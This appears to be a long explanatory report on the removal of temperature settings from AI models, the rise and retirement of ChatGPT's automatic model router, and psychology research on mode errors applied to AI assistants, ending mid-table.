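*Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a third-party summary, reports that Anthropic advises programmers to leave the settings out and describe the style they want instead. It also reports that, according to Anthropic, a temperature of zero never guaranteed the same output every time, though people had used it for that purpose. Tiny differences in a computer's arithmetic can decide which of two nearly tied words is chosen, and the rest of the reply then follows from that word. This suggests programmers have lost less than they believed, but it doesn't explain why the control was removed.

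Google began enforcing its advice in July 2026 with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which ignore all three settings. Google says future generations will return an error instead. It tells programmers who want more consistent output to write explicit rules in the system prompt. Google also stopped letting programmers write the opening words of the model's reply, which they had done to force a particular format. A program that once began the reply with "Translation:" now has to ask for only the translation.

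These documents cover only Anthropic and Google. They don't show whether OpenAI's current models still accept a temperature setting, so it would be premature to say the whole industry has dropped it.

### What programmers objected to

Some programmers thought the companies' advice was wrong for their work. *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a post on Google's developer forum, disputed a note in Google's software that recommended a temperature of 1.0. According to the post, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to requests for small changes at that setting by rewriting other parts of the program, removing logs and introducing bugs, and it did far better at 0.3.

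This is one person's experience, without a measured comparison, but it doesn't contradict Google's warning. Google was mostly concerned with difficult reasoning, whereas this programmer wanted the model to leave things alone. Google says that Gemini 3.6 Flash makes fewer unwanted edits. If that's true, training has addressed the complaint. If it isn't, the programmer still can't adjust the temperature.

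Others objected to the disruption. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a programmer complained of more problems than the announcement had implied, including rejected sampling settings. Some Opus 4.7 requests from Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, failed because it was still sending a temperature. A user reported this in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, quoting an error message that named the setting, and Cursor confirmed in the thread that the fault was its own.

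### Settings that do nothing

The Cursor failure was annoying but easy to diagnose. A setting that a system accepts and then ignores is harder to notice, because the programmer gets a normal-looking answer and has no reason to investigate.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, told its customers that requests to Opus 4.7 with a temperature would succeed but that the value would be "silently ignored". The same request failed when a programmer sent it directly to Anthropic. The two Gemini models from July also ignore the setting, but later models will return an error instead.

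Suppose a programmer sets the temperature to zero in a tool that summarises medical notes, hoping that the same notes will always give the same summary. If the tool later switches to a model that ignores this setting, the zero stays in the code, and anyone who reviews the code will probably assume it still works. The summaries may now vary between runs. This doesn't necessarily make them less accurate, but the people responsible for the tool are wrong about how it behaves.

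Researchers could make a related mistake if they compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter. They would find no real difference and might conclude that temperature has no effect on that model, when they had never changed the temperature.

Automatic code checks catch only some of these problems. Anthropic says most of its software libraries still define the old fields so that they work with earlier models. A program can therefore pass the checks but fail when it runs. Anthropic's newer Python library rejects the fields itself. TanStack, which makes a library for working with several companies' models, moved temperature from its general options to the options for each company. According to TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, the old form now fails the checks and has no effect if the program runs anyway.

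Replacement controls can fail in the same way. According to a June 2026 notice in OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, OpenRouter ignored one of its effort-level settings on Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June. Customers who had switched from temperature to effort could have spent weeks adjusting a second control that had no effect.

### What replaces temperature

Effort levels are the most visible replacement. Gemini 3.6 Flash starts at medium and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at minimal, and programmers can raise either. Claude Opus 5 has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic suggests the lower levels to save time and money, and max for the most demanding work, but warns that max can lead to overthinking on simpler tasks.

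Within a level, the model varies how much it reasons from one request to the next, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. Programmers could once set an exact reasoning budget in tokens (pieces of text), but Opus 4.7 and later models reject that setting too. Google likewise describes its levels as relative allowances, not guarantees. The user now states roughly how much effort a task deserves, and the system infers how much reasoning to do.

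Anthropic changed the amount of reasoning behind each level name between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and advises programmers to test the levels again instead of carrying over an old choice. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* said that people who had never chosen a level in Claude Code, its programming assistant, would move to xhigh automatically. The default for Opus 5 is high. Opus 4.7 reasoned only on request, but Opus 5 reasons unless the programmer turns this off, so an unchanged program can produce more text and cost more to run.

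Effort and temperature control different things. More reasoning might help a model notice that two dates in Hale's career conflict, but it won't supply the name of his ship if the model never learned it and can't look it up. Effort also doesn't reliably control style. Anthropic says that lowering it reduces reasoning but doesn't reliably shorten the reply, and that programmers who want short answers should ask for them.

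That leaves written instructions, which can specify what the model should do when it lacks knowledge, such as "Name the ship only if you have a source, and otherwise say that you don't know." Setting the temperature to 0.2 can't specify this, and only makes the model more likely to name the *Resolute*.

Some evidence suggests that instructions work. In the résumé test at a temperature of zero, Indukuri and Agrawal found 62 errors without safeguards and none when they added only written rules, such as a ban on inventing companies. They did not test the rules alone at higher temperatures, but they suspect that models follow rules less closely at 1.0. If so, companies that fix the temperature at 1.0 have made instructions a slightly less dependable replacement for the control, though newer models may well follow rules better than GPT-4.1-nano did.

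Instructions vary a great deal in quality, however. Freeman and colleagues compared five ways of improving requests to GPT-5, with 100 runs of each, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. Adding structured data about the equipment in question led to an answer rated better than the plain request's every time. Having the model extract the facts before writing the answer did so only 34% of the time, although a revised version did well in a small follow-up. The researchers do not claim that the higher-rated answers were correct.

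Software without a temperature control still uses a temperature, because it has to draw each word from the model's probabilities. A company can fix the value, and Google may have chosen 1.0 for Gemini, judging by its earlier advice. Researchers have also tried varying the temperature automatically while a model writes. Fastowski and colleagues cite a 2023 method that adjusts it according to each word's relevance and a 2024 method that uses entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are.

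Entropy alone can't solve the problem that Mohsin and colleagues describe, because a model might spread its probabilities evenly over three ships whether it doesn't know the fact or is free to invent one. It might work better for a company to train the model to choose a temperature for each question, by rewarding accurate answers to factual questions and varied answers to creative ones. Users wouldn't need a temperature control, but the model would still have to infer which kind of question they were asking.

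## What happened when ChatGPT began choosing for its users?

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router that estimated how much reasoning each request needed. The router sent each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons before it answers. Thirteen months later, OpenAI removed this kind of switching from the last personal plans that still had it, except for switches made for safety.

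The router replaced a menu of models that took some effort to learn. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, by June 2025 people on the $20-a-month Plus plan could choose GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 or o4-mini, among others. Users could not tell from the names that o3 and o4-mini were reasoning models. GPT-4.1 was meant for programming, but o3 and o4-mini were also meant for harder programming problems.

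OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) told users that they no longer had to choose the "right" model. Paying users could still choose one, because their menu offered GPT-5 Thinking as well as the automatic system. Free users got only the automatic system, which they could influence through what they typed.

### How the router chose

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the thinking model as the successor to o3. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the request needed tools, and what the user explicitly asked for.

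The router would probably have sent "Tell me about the trial of Captain Hale" to the fast model. It would have been more likely to choose the thinking model if the user had pasted in three witness statements and asked which of them conflicted, and perhaps also if the question had required a search of court records. The router took account of stated intent as well as inferring it, so a user could also type "think hard about this", which is OpenAI's own example of explicit intent. None of these signals was meant to establish whether the user wanted a real Captain Hale or a fictional one, so the model that received the request still had to work that out.

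OpenAI continuously trained the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. If someone read a fast answer and then selected GPT-5 Thinking, the router had probably underestimated the question's difficulty. The router was therefore learning partly from the manual choices it was supposed to make unnecessary. Free users could not contribute any of these choices because they had no menu for selecting models.

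Preferences are a less reliable guide to accuracy. A user may prefer a quick, plausible account of Hale's trial to a correct one that takes a minute, especially if they can't tell that the quick one is wrong. Measured correctness should have counteracted this, but OpenAI did not explain how it weighed correctness against preferences. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the router's architecture among the details that OpenAI did not disclose.

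The choice of model moderately affected accuracy. OpenAI tested each model separately, without web access, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The thinking model got 55% right and 40% wrong, and the fast model got 46% right and 47% wrong. ChatGPT could normally search the web, so these figures overstate how often its users saw errors.

Usage limits also affected which model replied, because smaller "mini" versions took over once a user reached them. The mini thinking model answered 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and left about half unanswered. A question asked in the evening could therefore go to a less knowledgeable model than the same question asked that morning, even if the user wanted the same thing both times.

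### The first week

The router failed almost immediately. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it had stopped working for part of the previous day, which had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was.

Users could not easily diagnose this. Fortune (2025) reported that many had assumed GPT-5 was a single new model, when it was a group of models of varying strength and cost. Someone who received a poor answer could easily have blamed the new technology when the fault lay with the router, which assigned their question to a model. Fortune also reported that many people blamed the router for the disappointing launch, though experts told the magazine that routing could be the future of AI as models become more resource-intensive.

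At launch, OpenAI had simplified ChatGPT to "a single auto-switching system". Five days later, on 12 August, it let paying users choose between Auto, which kept the router, and Fast or Thinking, which bypassed it. OpenAI said most users would want Auto. It also put GPT-4o back in the menu for everyone who paid, and added a switch that revealed o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Thinking mini. A Plus user who turned this on had eight options.

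GPT-4o returned largely because some users preferred its manner, not because of routing errors. Even a perfect router would have chosen only between two GPT-5 models. On 15 August, OpenAI acknowledged that users had found GPT-5 too reserved and made its default personality warmer. The news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI had promised notice before removing GPT-4o again. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice in January 2026 and retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

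### What the usage figures show

Altman published the best-known evidence in the router's favour a few days after the launch. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%.

Before ChatGPT began choosing for its users, 93% of Plus subscribers did not use a reasoning model on a typical day, even though their subscription included them. Some had only easy questions. Others presumably didn't know what "o3" meant, or never opened the menu. Most Bing users had also stayed on the default, with no clear loss of accuracy. But ChatGPT's reasoning models did better on difficult questions, so users who didn't switch to them could get worse answers.

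The figure for free users is better evidence of the router's effect. Plus users could select GPT-5 Thinking by hand, and some of their increase to 24% may have come from people trying a new model in its first week. Free users couldn't select it at launch, so the router must have caused most of their increase, either automatically or because they asked it to think hard.

Neither figure shows that answers improved. Altman counted people who used a reasoning model at least once in a day, so someone who got one reasoned answer out of fifty counted the same as someone who got fifty. The figures also don't show whether the router used reasoning for the questions that benefited from it.

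The SimpleQA scores give a rough idea of how much routing could affect accuracy. If the router had moved a random tenth of these questions from the fast model to the thinking model, the overall share of wrong answers would have fallen from 47% to 46.3%. A good router would do better by picking the questions the fast model was likely to fail. To find out whether this one did, OpenAI would have had to give both models the same real requests and compare the results with the router's choices.

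### Sensitive conversations

OpenAI soon began using the router to make guesses about the user as well as the task. It sent parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models.

In late September 2025, some users complained that ChatGPT was switching models without telling them. Many had chosen GPT-4o, which OpenAI had restored the month before. The menu still showed their choice while another model wrote some of the replies.

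OpenAI addressed the practice in its notes for 3 October. It had retrained GPT-5 Instant with advice from mental health experts, and said the model now handled such conversations as well as the thinking model did. ChatGPT would therefore send them to GPT-5 Instant, which replied faster, whenever the user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model. On secrecy, OpenAI said only that ChatGPT would "continue to tell users which model is active when asked".

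This is a weak answer to the complaint, because people have to suspect a switch before they think to ask about it, and can then check only one message at a time. A notice beside each affected reply would have told them without their having to ask. Such a notice could make a distressed person feel that the assistant had handed them off, but that is a reason to word it carefully rather than omit it.

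OpenAI had a better case for moving people off GPT-4o. In its sycophancy tests, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast GPT-5 model 0.052 and the thinking model 0.040. A model that tends to agree with its user is poorly suited to helping someone in despair. But the tests covered ordinary conversations, and OpenAI said that emotional dependency and distress were particularly hard to measure. The scores are therefore better evidence for the switch than for how well the replacement handled a crisis.

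The router could also misjudge who was in distress. It might have mistaken a novelist who asked for a character's last letter from his prison cell for a user writing about themselves. OpenAI did not give an error rate in its October notes.

### Why free users lost the router

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for users on the free plan and Go, a cheaper paid plan. Their requests now went to GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from the tools menu. OpenAI said it did this "to maximize choice".

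That explanation is hard to accept as it stands. OpenAI could have given free users a Thinking option and kept the router, as it had for paying users in August. Instead, it added the option and removed the router, even though Altman's figures suggest that few people choose a reasoning model when they have to select it themselves.

Wired reported more practical reasons. Reasoning models took longer to reply, many people were unwilling to wait, and the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. These models were also more expensive to run. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures for any of this.

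The claim about daily use is a little hard to reconcile with Altman's numbers. If only 7% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day, slow answers could have noticeably reduced the total only by driving away a fair number of that small group, or by affecting many more people by December than in August. Either is possible. If slow answers did reduce daily use, the router failed to account for how long users were willing to wait, which its four signals did not cover. A user might ask a difficult question but not care enough about the answer to wait a minute for it.

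The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argued that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers are often better. Better explanations might have helped, but not for someone who only wanted an answer to a small question. OpenAI later worked on the delay itself, and since October 2026 GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking, then add to its reply.

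### Did the router save OpenAI money?

Some observers suspected from the start that the router was meant to cut costs. Where's Your Ed At's *How Does GPT-5 Work?* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that sending people to the mini models let OpenAI serve them more cheaply. The mini models were cheaper to run, but OpenAI said they took over when a user reached a limit. OpenAI could impose such limits without a router, and had already done so in ChatGPT with GPT-4.1 mini.

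Among free users, however, the router raised the share who used a reasoning model each day from under 1% to 7%, which must have increased OpenAI's costs unless the router saved a great deal elsewhere. When OpenAI removed the router, it moved these users to what The Decoder called the fastest and cheapest model in the new series. This probably saved money, which fits Wired's report that cost played a part in the decision.

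The effect on Plus users is harder to judge, because someone who had used o3 for everything and then left ChatGPT on Auto would have used less computing time, even as other people began to use reasoning models for the first time. Altman's figures count people, not computing time, so the total computing time for Plus users could have fallen. But the share of Plus users who used reasoning models more than tripled, and it would take a large drop in computing time among the heaviest users to offset that.

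The router most likely raised OpenAI's costs at first, whatever the company had hoped. A stronger reason to be suspicious of the router is the control it gave OpenAI. The company could change how readily the router chose the thinking model, and users would have had trouble noticing.

A manual setting doesn't fully prevent this. In September 2025 OpenAI let Plus and Pro users choose how long GPT-5 Thinking thought. Plus users could pick Standard or Extended, and users on Pro, the most expensive personal plan, could also pick Light or Heavy. The choice stayed in force until the user changed it. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time for Standard and Light, saying that users preferred faster responses. It unintentionally shortened Extended too, so people who had chosen longer thinking got less of it under the same label until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February.

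OpenAI disclosed all of this in a note on the day of the correction. Shorter thinking also costs less, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI made the decision for speed or to save money.

### From Auto to a slider

Paying users kept the router for longer, but OpenAI made it steadily less prominent. In March 2026 OpenAI removed Auto from the main menu, which now listed Instant, Thinking and Pro. Auto became a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking" on a separate configuration screen. TechRadar found the setting on by default, while OpenAI said it would be on for people whose last chat used Auto.

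On 10 June OpenAI redesigned the menu around levels of effort. It renamed "Thinking – Standard" to Medium, "Thinking – Extended" to High and "Thinking – Heavy" to Extra High, and removed Light. Users could still let Instant switch to Medium when a question required it. The order of the options was now obvious from their names, unlike with "o3" and "GPT-4.1". That month OpenAI also let paying users on phones hold down the send button to choose a model for one message without changing their default.

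Model names remained. In July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna, and Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) offered readers help telling them apart. Sol, the flagship, was only for paying users. People using ordinary chat had fewer models to choose from, because Terra and Luna were selectable only in Work, which carries out longer tasks, and Codex, which writes software. In August OpenAI added a slider to ordinary chat for setting how much the model thinks, and gave free and Go users a Think button.

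On 14 September OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro users as well. It had promoted this switching as a convenience, and gave no reason in its notes for retiring it. According to the notes, ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety purposes, a use of routing that had drawn complaints of secrecy.

OpenAI is releasing the current version, GPT-6.2, to paying users in stages. The table covers ordinary chat and is based on the early December 2026 version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

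| Plan | Levels a user can select | Does Instant add thinking automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Instant, or the Think button, both on GPT-5.6 Luna | No |
| Plus | Instant, Medium, High | No |
| Pro | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro | No |
| Business | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro | Yes, if "Higher intelligence" is on |

For paying users with the newest menu, "Latest" means GPT-6.2 at every level up to Extra High. The Pro level still uses GPT-6 Pro, which disappears from the menu while GPT-6.2 is selected. People who chose "Latest" when it meant GPT-6 moved to GPT-6.2 automatically, while those who chose GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on it. Choosing "Latest" lets OpenAI change the model, so a user who wants consistent behaviour has to pick one by name.

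ChatGPT still makes some choices for its users. When a user reaches a thinking limit, it may continue the conversation on another model. On the $200 Pro plan, it automatically moves users who run out of their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium. GPT-6 also chooses whether to answer in plain text or add diagrams and interactive tools, though users can change a setting to see fewer of them.

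The amount of thinking can also vary within a level. In November 2025, while the router was still in use, GPT-5.1 Instant began to reason lightly on harder questions, and GPT-5.1 Thinking began to adjust its thinking time more closely to the task. OpenAI had said at the GPT-5 launch it planned to combine the router and its models into a single model. If later versions work like GPT-5.1, part of the router's job has moved into the models, where users can't see it or switch it off.

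Automatic model choice has also returned in ChatGPT's agents. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", which pursue a user's goals between conversations and report back. In November, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI announced that dots would choose their own models and could use different ones for different parts of the same task (Sood, 2026, *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*). The models include GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable, and the faster GPT-6.1 Terra, which Sottiaux said would help bring dots to more people.

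A router suits a dot better than a chat window. A dot may take dozens of steps while its user is away, so nobody is there to choose a model for each step or to wait at the screen while a slow model runs. The user is also less likely to notice a bad choice, because they see the finished work and not the step where a weaker model went wrong.

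## What mistakes do people make under each design?

Mistakes can happen when people fail to tell a system what they want or when the system fails to infer it. On a typical day, most ChatGPT subscribers didn't use the reasoning models they were paying for, and the router OpenAI built to choose for them broke down within a day of its launch. Psychologists studied how people lose track of a machine's settings decades before AI assistants existed, and much of what they learned also applies to machines that choose their own settings.

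Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined about 1,000 slips, or unintended actions, such as putting the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup. He called one group mode errors, in which a person misjudges the situation and does something that would have been right if the judgement had been correct. In one example, a person picked up a ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in" at it.

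Most of the mode errors in Norman's collection involved computers. Text editors of the time had one mode for typing text and another for giving commands, and people often typed in the wrong one. In one experimental editor, anyone who typed the word "edit" in command mode deleted the whole manuscript and lost the ability to undo the deletion.

Norman also wrote that people notice a slip only when they see a difference between what they meant to do and what happened, so a slip with no visible result can go undetected for a long time. He thought failures to act were harder to notice than wrong actions. If someone forgets both the action and the reason for it, almost nothing remains to alert them or anyone watching.

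### The pedal experiments

In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) tested whether people make fewer mode errors if they can see or feel which mode they are in. They built a simplified version of vi, a text editor with a reputation for causing such errors. The keys h, j, k and l move the cursor in its navigation mode and type letters in its insert mode.

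Twenty-four people, half of them experienced vi users, had to insert a string of letters after every capitalised word in a text, which meant switching modes 75 times in each direction. Every few seconds a second computer beeped until they clicked a numbered button on it. They then had to return to the text and work out which mode they had left the editor in.

Each person tried four versions. In two, they pressed "i" to start inserting text and Escape to stop. In the other two, they had to hold down a piano's sustain pedal while inserting text. One keyboard version and one pedal version also turned the screen dark pink during insert mode.

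The pedal and the pink screen both reduced mode errors, but the pedal reduced them more. It accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in error counts, depending on how strictly the researchers defined an error, compared with 4% to 5% for the screen colour. People with the pedal also resumed editing sooner after an interruption. The pink screen made no significant difference to that delay, perhaps because people still had to think about what the colour meant.

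The experienced users made more mode errors on average than the novices, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Sellen and colleagues suggest that carelessness caused the experienced users few problems because they were good at fixing their errors. Many of these users had also learned to press Escape an extra time to be sure which mode they were in.

Sellen and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 15 experienced users, to check whether the pedal had helped only because it freed people's fingers. They added a latching pedal, which turned insert mode on with one press and off with another. People made significantly fewer errors with the held pedal than with either the latching pedal or the keyboard. On the stricter count of errors, the latching pedal was no better than the keyboard. Using a foot was therefore not enough, and the benefit came from having to hold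 the pedal down to keep the mode on. The held pedal caused some timing errors, about one per person, when someone pressed or released it a fraction of a second too early or late. Even so, 11 of the 15 liked it best.

### When the machine changes its own mode

Sellen's editor changed mode only when the user told it to. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied airliners' flight management systems, which can fly a programmed route from take-off to landing. These systems change mode by themselves when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or enters a condition they are designed to prevent, so a pilot can be wrong about the mode without having forgotten anything.

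Sarter and Woods give the example of a 1990 crash at Bangalore, India. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Within that range, the selection also switched the aircraft into a mode that set the engines to idle and ignored the programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

Sarter and Woods also put 20 airline pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen of the pilots had considerable experience of the aircraft, a Boeing 737-300, and the other six were finishing their training on it. Before take-off, Sarter and Woods asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. The automatic throttle controls the engines until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, so the throttles will move forward again if the pilot pulls them back without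 disconnecting the automatic throttle. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. Three of the 16 realised their mistake when asked about it directly, and one of the four who answered correctly was only following what he took to be standard procedure.

The 16 pilots were answering a question, and some might have reacted correctly in a real emergency. But Sarter and Woods also found that a few of the pilots who got this wrong could describe the throttle's modes accurately after the flight, so they knew the facts but had not applied them when they needed to.

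Several pilots entered a new target for the aircraft without activating a mode that would act on it, and were surprised when nothing happened. Sarter and Woods think the pilots were treating the system like a human colleague, who would have understood from the target alone what they wanted.

### Mode errors with an assistant

Most modes in AI assistants resemble the latching pedal. The user selects one, turns to something else, and the software keeps it on.

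Suppose a lawyer spends Sunday evening writing a courtroom drama with her assistant in creative mode. On Monday she asks it for a case that supports a client's argument. The request would be sensible in precise mode, but the assistant is still in creative mode and may invent a case with plausible parties, a court and a year. She has made a mode error in Norman's sense. She may know that the assistant invents things in creative mode, just as some of the pilots knew how the throttle worked, and still not think of it while concentrating on her client.

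People in the pedal experiments had to remember the mode for a few seconds, but the lawyer has to remember it overnight. That probably makes forgetting more likely, though Sellen and colleagues did not test long gaps. A coloured interface like Bing Chat's may help in the same way as the pink screen, if the user looks at it and remembers what the colour means. Settings that apply beyond the current chat, such as ChatGPT's personalities, are riskier because a choice made for one conversation can affect others that the user may not open again for days.

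A choice that applies to only one message is the closest equivalent to a held pedal. In ChatGPT's phone app, for example, users can hold down the send button to pick a model for that message. They can't leave such a choice on by accident, but they can forget to make it.

An assistant could also try to catch the error by warning the lawyer that she is in creative mode. Sarter and Woods considered similar safeguards for cockpits and found that, unless each intention has only one permissible action, the system has to infer what the user intends before it can judge whether an action is a mistake. A system that couldn't do this would have to question almost everything the user did. To warn the lawyer at the right moment, the assistant would need to recognise that she wanted a real case, which is the inference the switch was supposed to make unnecessary. If it could do that reliably, it could ignore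 the creative setting and look for a real case.

Other users never change the mode. Most Bing Chat users stayed on its default, and Norman's point about omissions suggests why few would have noticed any harm. A user who gets a mediocre answer from the default has nothing to compare it with. People may also decide that switching isn't worth the trouble. That is a reasonable choice rather than a slip, although they get the same answer.

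Misread labels cause a different problem. The lawyer who forgot about creative mode would have chosen correctly if she had thought about it. Someone who thinks "creative" means a livelier tone, and doesn't realise that it also permits invention, will choose wrongly however carefully they think. A pink screen or a pedal can't help them, because they know which mode they are in but misunderstand what it does. Sarter and Woods make a similar distinction between pilots' faulty understanding of the automation and displays that fail to show its state, and they recommend training for the first and better displays for the second. Few people will take a course in using a chatbot, so they have to learn what a mode does mostly from its label. Neumann and colleagues point out that assistants currently give users little information about what each mode changes.

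"Precise" may be the riskiest label because users can easily take it to mean "verified". A precise mode might lower the temperature, shorten the answer or discourage speculation, but none of these changes checks a claim against a source. In the study of dietary supplements, Bing's Precise mode wrongly endorsed more products than Creative did. A user who reads "precise" as a guarantee may skip a check they would have made in creative mode, and could then accept more errors overall even if the mode made the assistant slightly more accurate.

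A company can also change what a label means after the user has learned it, as OpenAI did by accident with Extended thinking in ChatGPT. People who had correctly selected that level and remembered doing so were still wrong about how the system was behaving.

### When the assistant guesses

Without a menu, people can't leave the wrong setting on, but the assistant can still be in the wrong state. It may treat a question about a sea captain as history in one conversation and as fiction in another. Its interpretation of what the user wants works much like a mode that the system sets for itself, and the user can be mistaken about which mode is active without having forgotten anything, as the pilot was at Bangalore.

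The simplest failure is that the assistant misreads what the user wants. The lawyer asks for a case while an outline of her play is still in the conversation, and the assistant assumes that she wants one for the plot. It uses the context as designed but draws the wrong conclusion. She receives an invented case that looks real, as with the creative mode left on overnight.

An assistant that infers intent can also be unpredictable. If the lawyer phrases the same request slightly differently another day, she may get a real case and conclude that the assistant is reliable for legal research. With a switch, she could at least learn a rule such as "check the setting before asking for citations". A rule is much harder to learn when the assistant's interpretation depends on the wording, the earlier conversation and perhaps a memory from last month.

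In some products, users cannot see or correct the system's guess. The menus in Microsoft's Office 2000 hid commands a person rarely used. Findlater and McGrenere report in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* that users could not view or change the record the software based its choices on. They could only erase it or turn the feature off.

Menus like these led to some of the few controlled comparisons between systems that adapt themselves and systems that users adapt. In their 2004 experiment, Findlater and McGrenere gave 27 students three kinds of menu, each with four easily reached places at the top:

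| Menu | Who filled the top four places |
|---|---|
| Static | The researchers, with the items that the task used most |
| Adaptable | The user, by clicking arrow buttons |
| Adaptive | The software, with items the user had chosen often or recently |

The researchers based the task on 20 weeks of an office administrator's real use of Microsoft Word, but replaced the commands with names of cities, drinks and the like so that knowing Word would not help. The students made 200 selections with each menu, took a short break and then made the same 200 again. They could customise the adaptable menu only during the break.

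The static menu was significantly faster than the adaptive one. The adaptable menu was also faster than the adaptive one under some conditions, and most of the students preferred it overall. On this evidence, people did better when the software did not change their menus, and they liked controlling the changes themselves.

However, the experiment favoured the menus that didn't adapt themselves. The researchers designed the static menu knowing exactly what the students would need, and the students customised theirs after seeing the entire sequence, which they then repeated exactly. Few people know their future needs that well, and many don't bother to customise anything. Findlater and McGrenere cite a study in which Unix users did little customising because of the time, the difficulty and a lack of interest. They also cite Greenberg and Witten's experiment, in which an adaptive telephone directory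 was faster than a fixed one. So adaptive menus are not always slower, and their speed depends largely on how accurately they predict what users need.

*Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) reports a study that varied how accurate the adaptation was and how easily users could predict it. Improving either one made people much more satisfied. Greater accuracy also improved their performance and led them to use the adaptive part of the interface more. This gives some support to companies that expect better models to make inference more acceptable. It also suggests that people value being able to predict what the software will do, as well as its accuracy.

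Studies of adaptive menus are an imperfect guide to assistants. When an adaptive menu guesses wrong, it puts a command in an awkward place, but the user still chooses the command. An assistant acts on its guess and returns a finished answer, so a wrong guess can do far more harm than a brief delay. On the other hand, people find things in menus partly by remembering where they are, and an adaptive menu disrupts that memory each time it rearranges itself, a problem that chat windows don't have. The menu studies therefore probably understate the harm of a wrong guess and overstate the drawbacks of adapting when the guess is right.

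### When people want to choose

Neumann and colleagues asked 109 English-speaking users how much influence they wanted over an assistant's system prompt, and when. About 79% wanted some. The largest group, 22 people, wanted to set their own preferences without writing a prompt from scratch. Sixteen preferred to pick from preset options, which are close to modes, and 15 preferred the system prompt to adapt automatically. Only nine wanted to edit it without restriction. One participant who didn't want full control said they wouldn't be confident about how their changes would affect the quality of the answers.

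Presets and automatic adaptation nearly tied in the survey, so the results don't favour either design. They do suggest that preferences vary, and that many people would like something between a fixed menu and an empty text box.

On timing, the people who wanted influence could choose several moments:

| When they wanted influence | Share |
|---|---|
| In settings, whenever they liked | 46.5% |
| When first using the assistant | 38.4% |
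| At the start of a session | 36.0% |
| At the start of a chat | about 35% |
| When the assistant behaved unexpectedly | 22.1% |

Many participants seem to have wanted to make these choices before starting work and not be interrupted later. One liked the settings page because it was available when needed and did not interrupt the conversation. Another said, "I often switch between work and personal mode and they require different things."

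This preference is understandable, but people are most likely to forget a choice they made once on a settings page, and nothing in the conversation may remind them of it. Making them repeat the choice, as the held pedal does, prevents this but is a nuisance. Asking them to choose at the start of each chat or session may be a reasonable compromise. It is a natural pause that often marks a change of task, and a setting that expired with the chat could not affect later chats. Of the 16 people who wanted presets, seven chose the start of a session and five chose first use, though these numbers are too small to establish much.

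The survey recorded what people thought they would like, without any observation of them using these controls, and people can misjudge what helps them. In the first pedal experiment, the pedal reduced errors for experienced vi users, but of the 11 whom the researchers could classify, only five preferred it and another five preferred the keyboard.

### Equal error rates can hide unequal harm

None of these studies compared a mode menu with inferred intent on a current AI assistant. A hypothetical example with invented numbers can still show what such a comparison would have to measure.

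Suppose users send 1,000 requests to an assistant with a creative/precise switch. For 200 of them, the switch is in the wrong position, and users forget to change it a quarter of the time, so 50 requests (5%) go wrong. Another 1,000 requests go to an assistant with no switch, which infers what users want and also misreads 50. A company that looked only at the error rate would conclude that the designs were equally good.

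The totals don't distinguish invented answers to factual requests from factual answers to creative ones. The invented answers are harder to notice, as in the Captain Hale example. Suppose users of the first assistant tend to leave creative mode on, so 40 of its 50 errors are invented answers to factual requests. Suppose also that the second assistant tends to answer factually when it is unsure what the user wants, so only ten of its errors are of this kind.

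The designs may also differ in how easily users notice an invented answer. A label that reads "creative" might prompt some people to check. Suppose that users catch half of the invented answers when there is a label on the screen, and only a fifth when there isn't. They then miss 20 with the switch and eight without it. But the result reverses if the errors run the other way, with users tending to leave precise mode on and the second assistant leaning towards fiction:

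| Hypothetical case, per 1,000 requests | Total errors | Invented answers to factual requests | Invented answers that users miss |
|---|---|---|---|
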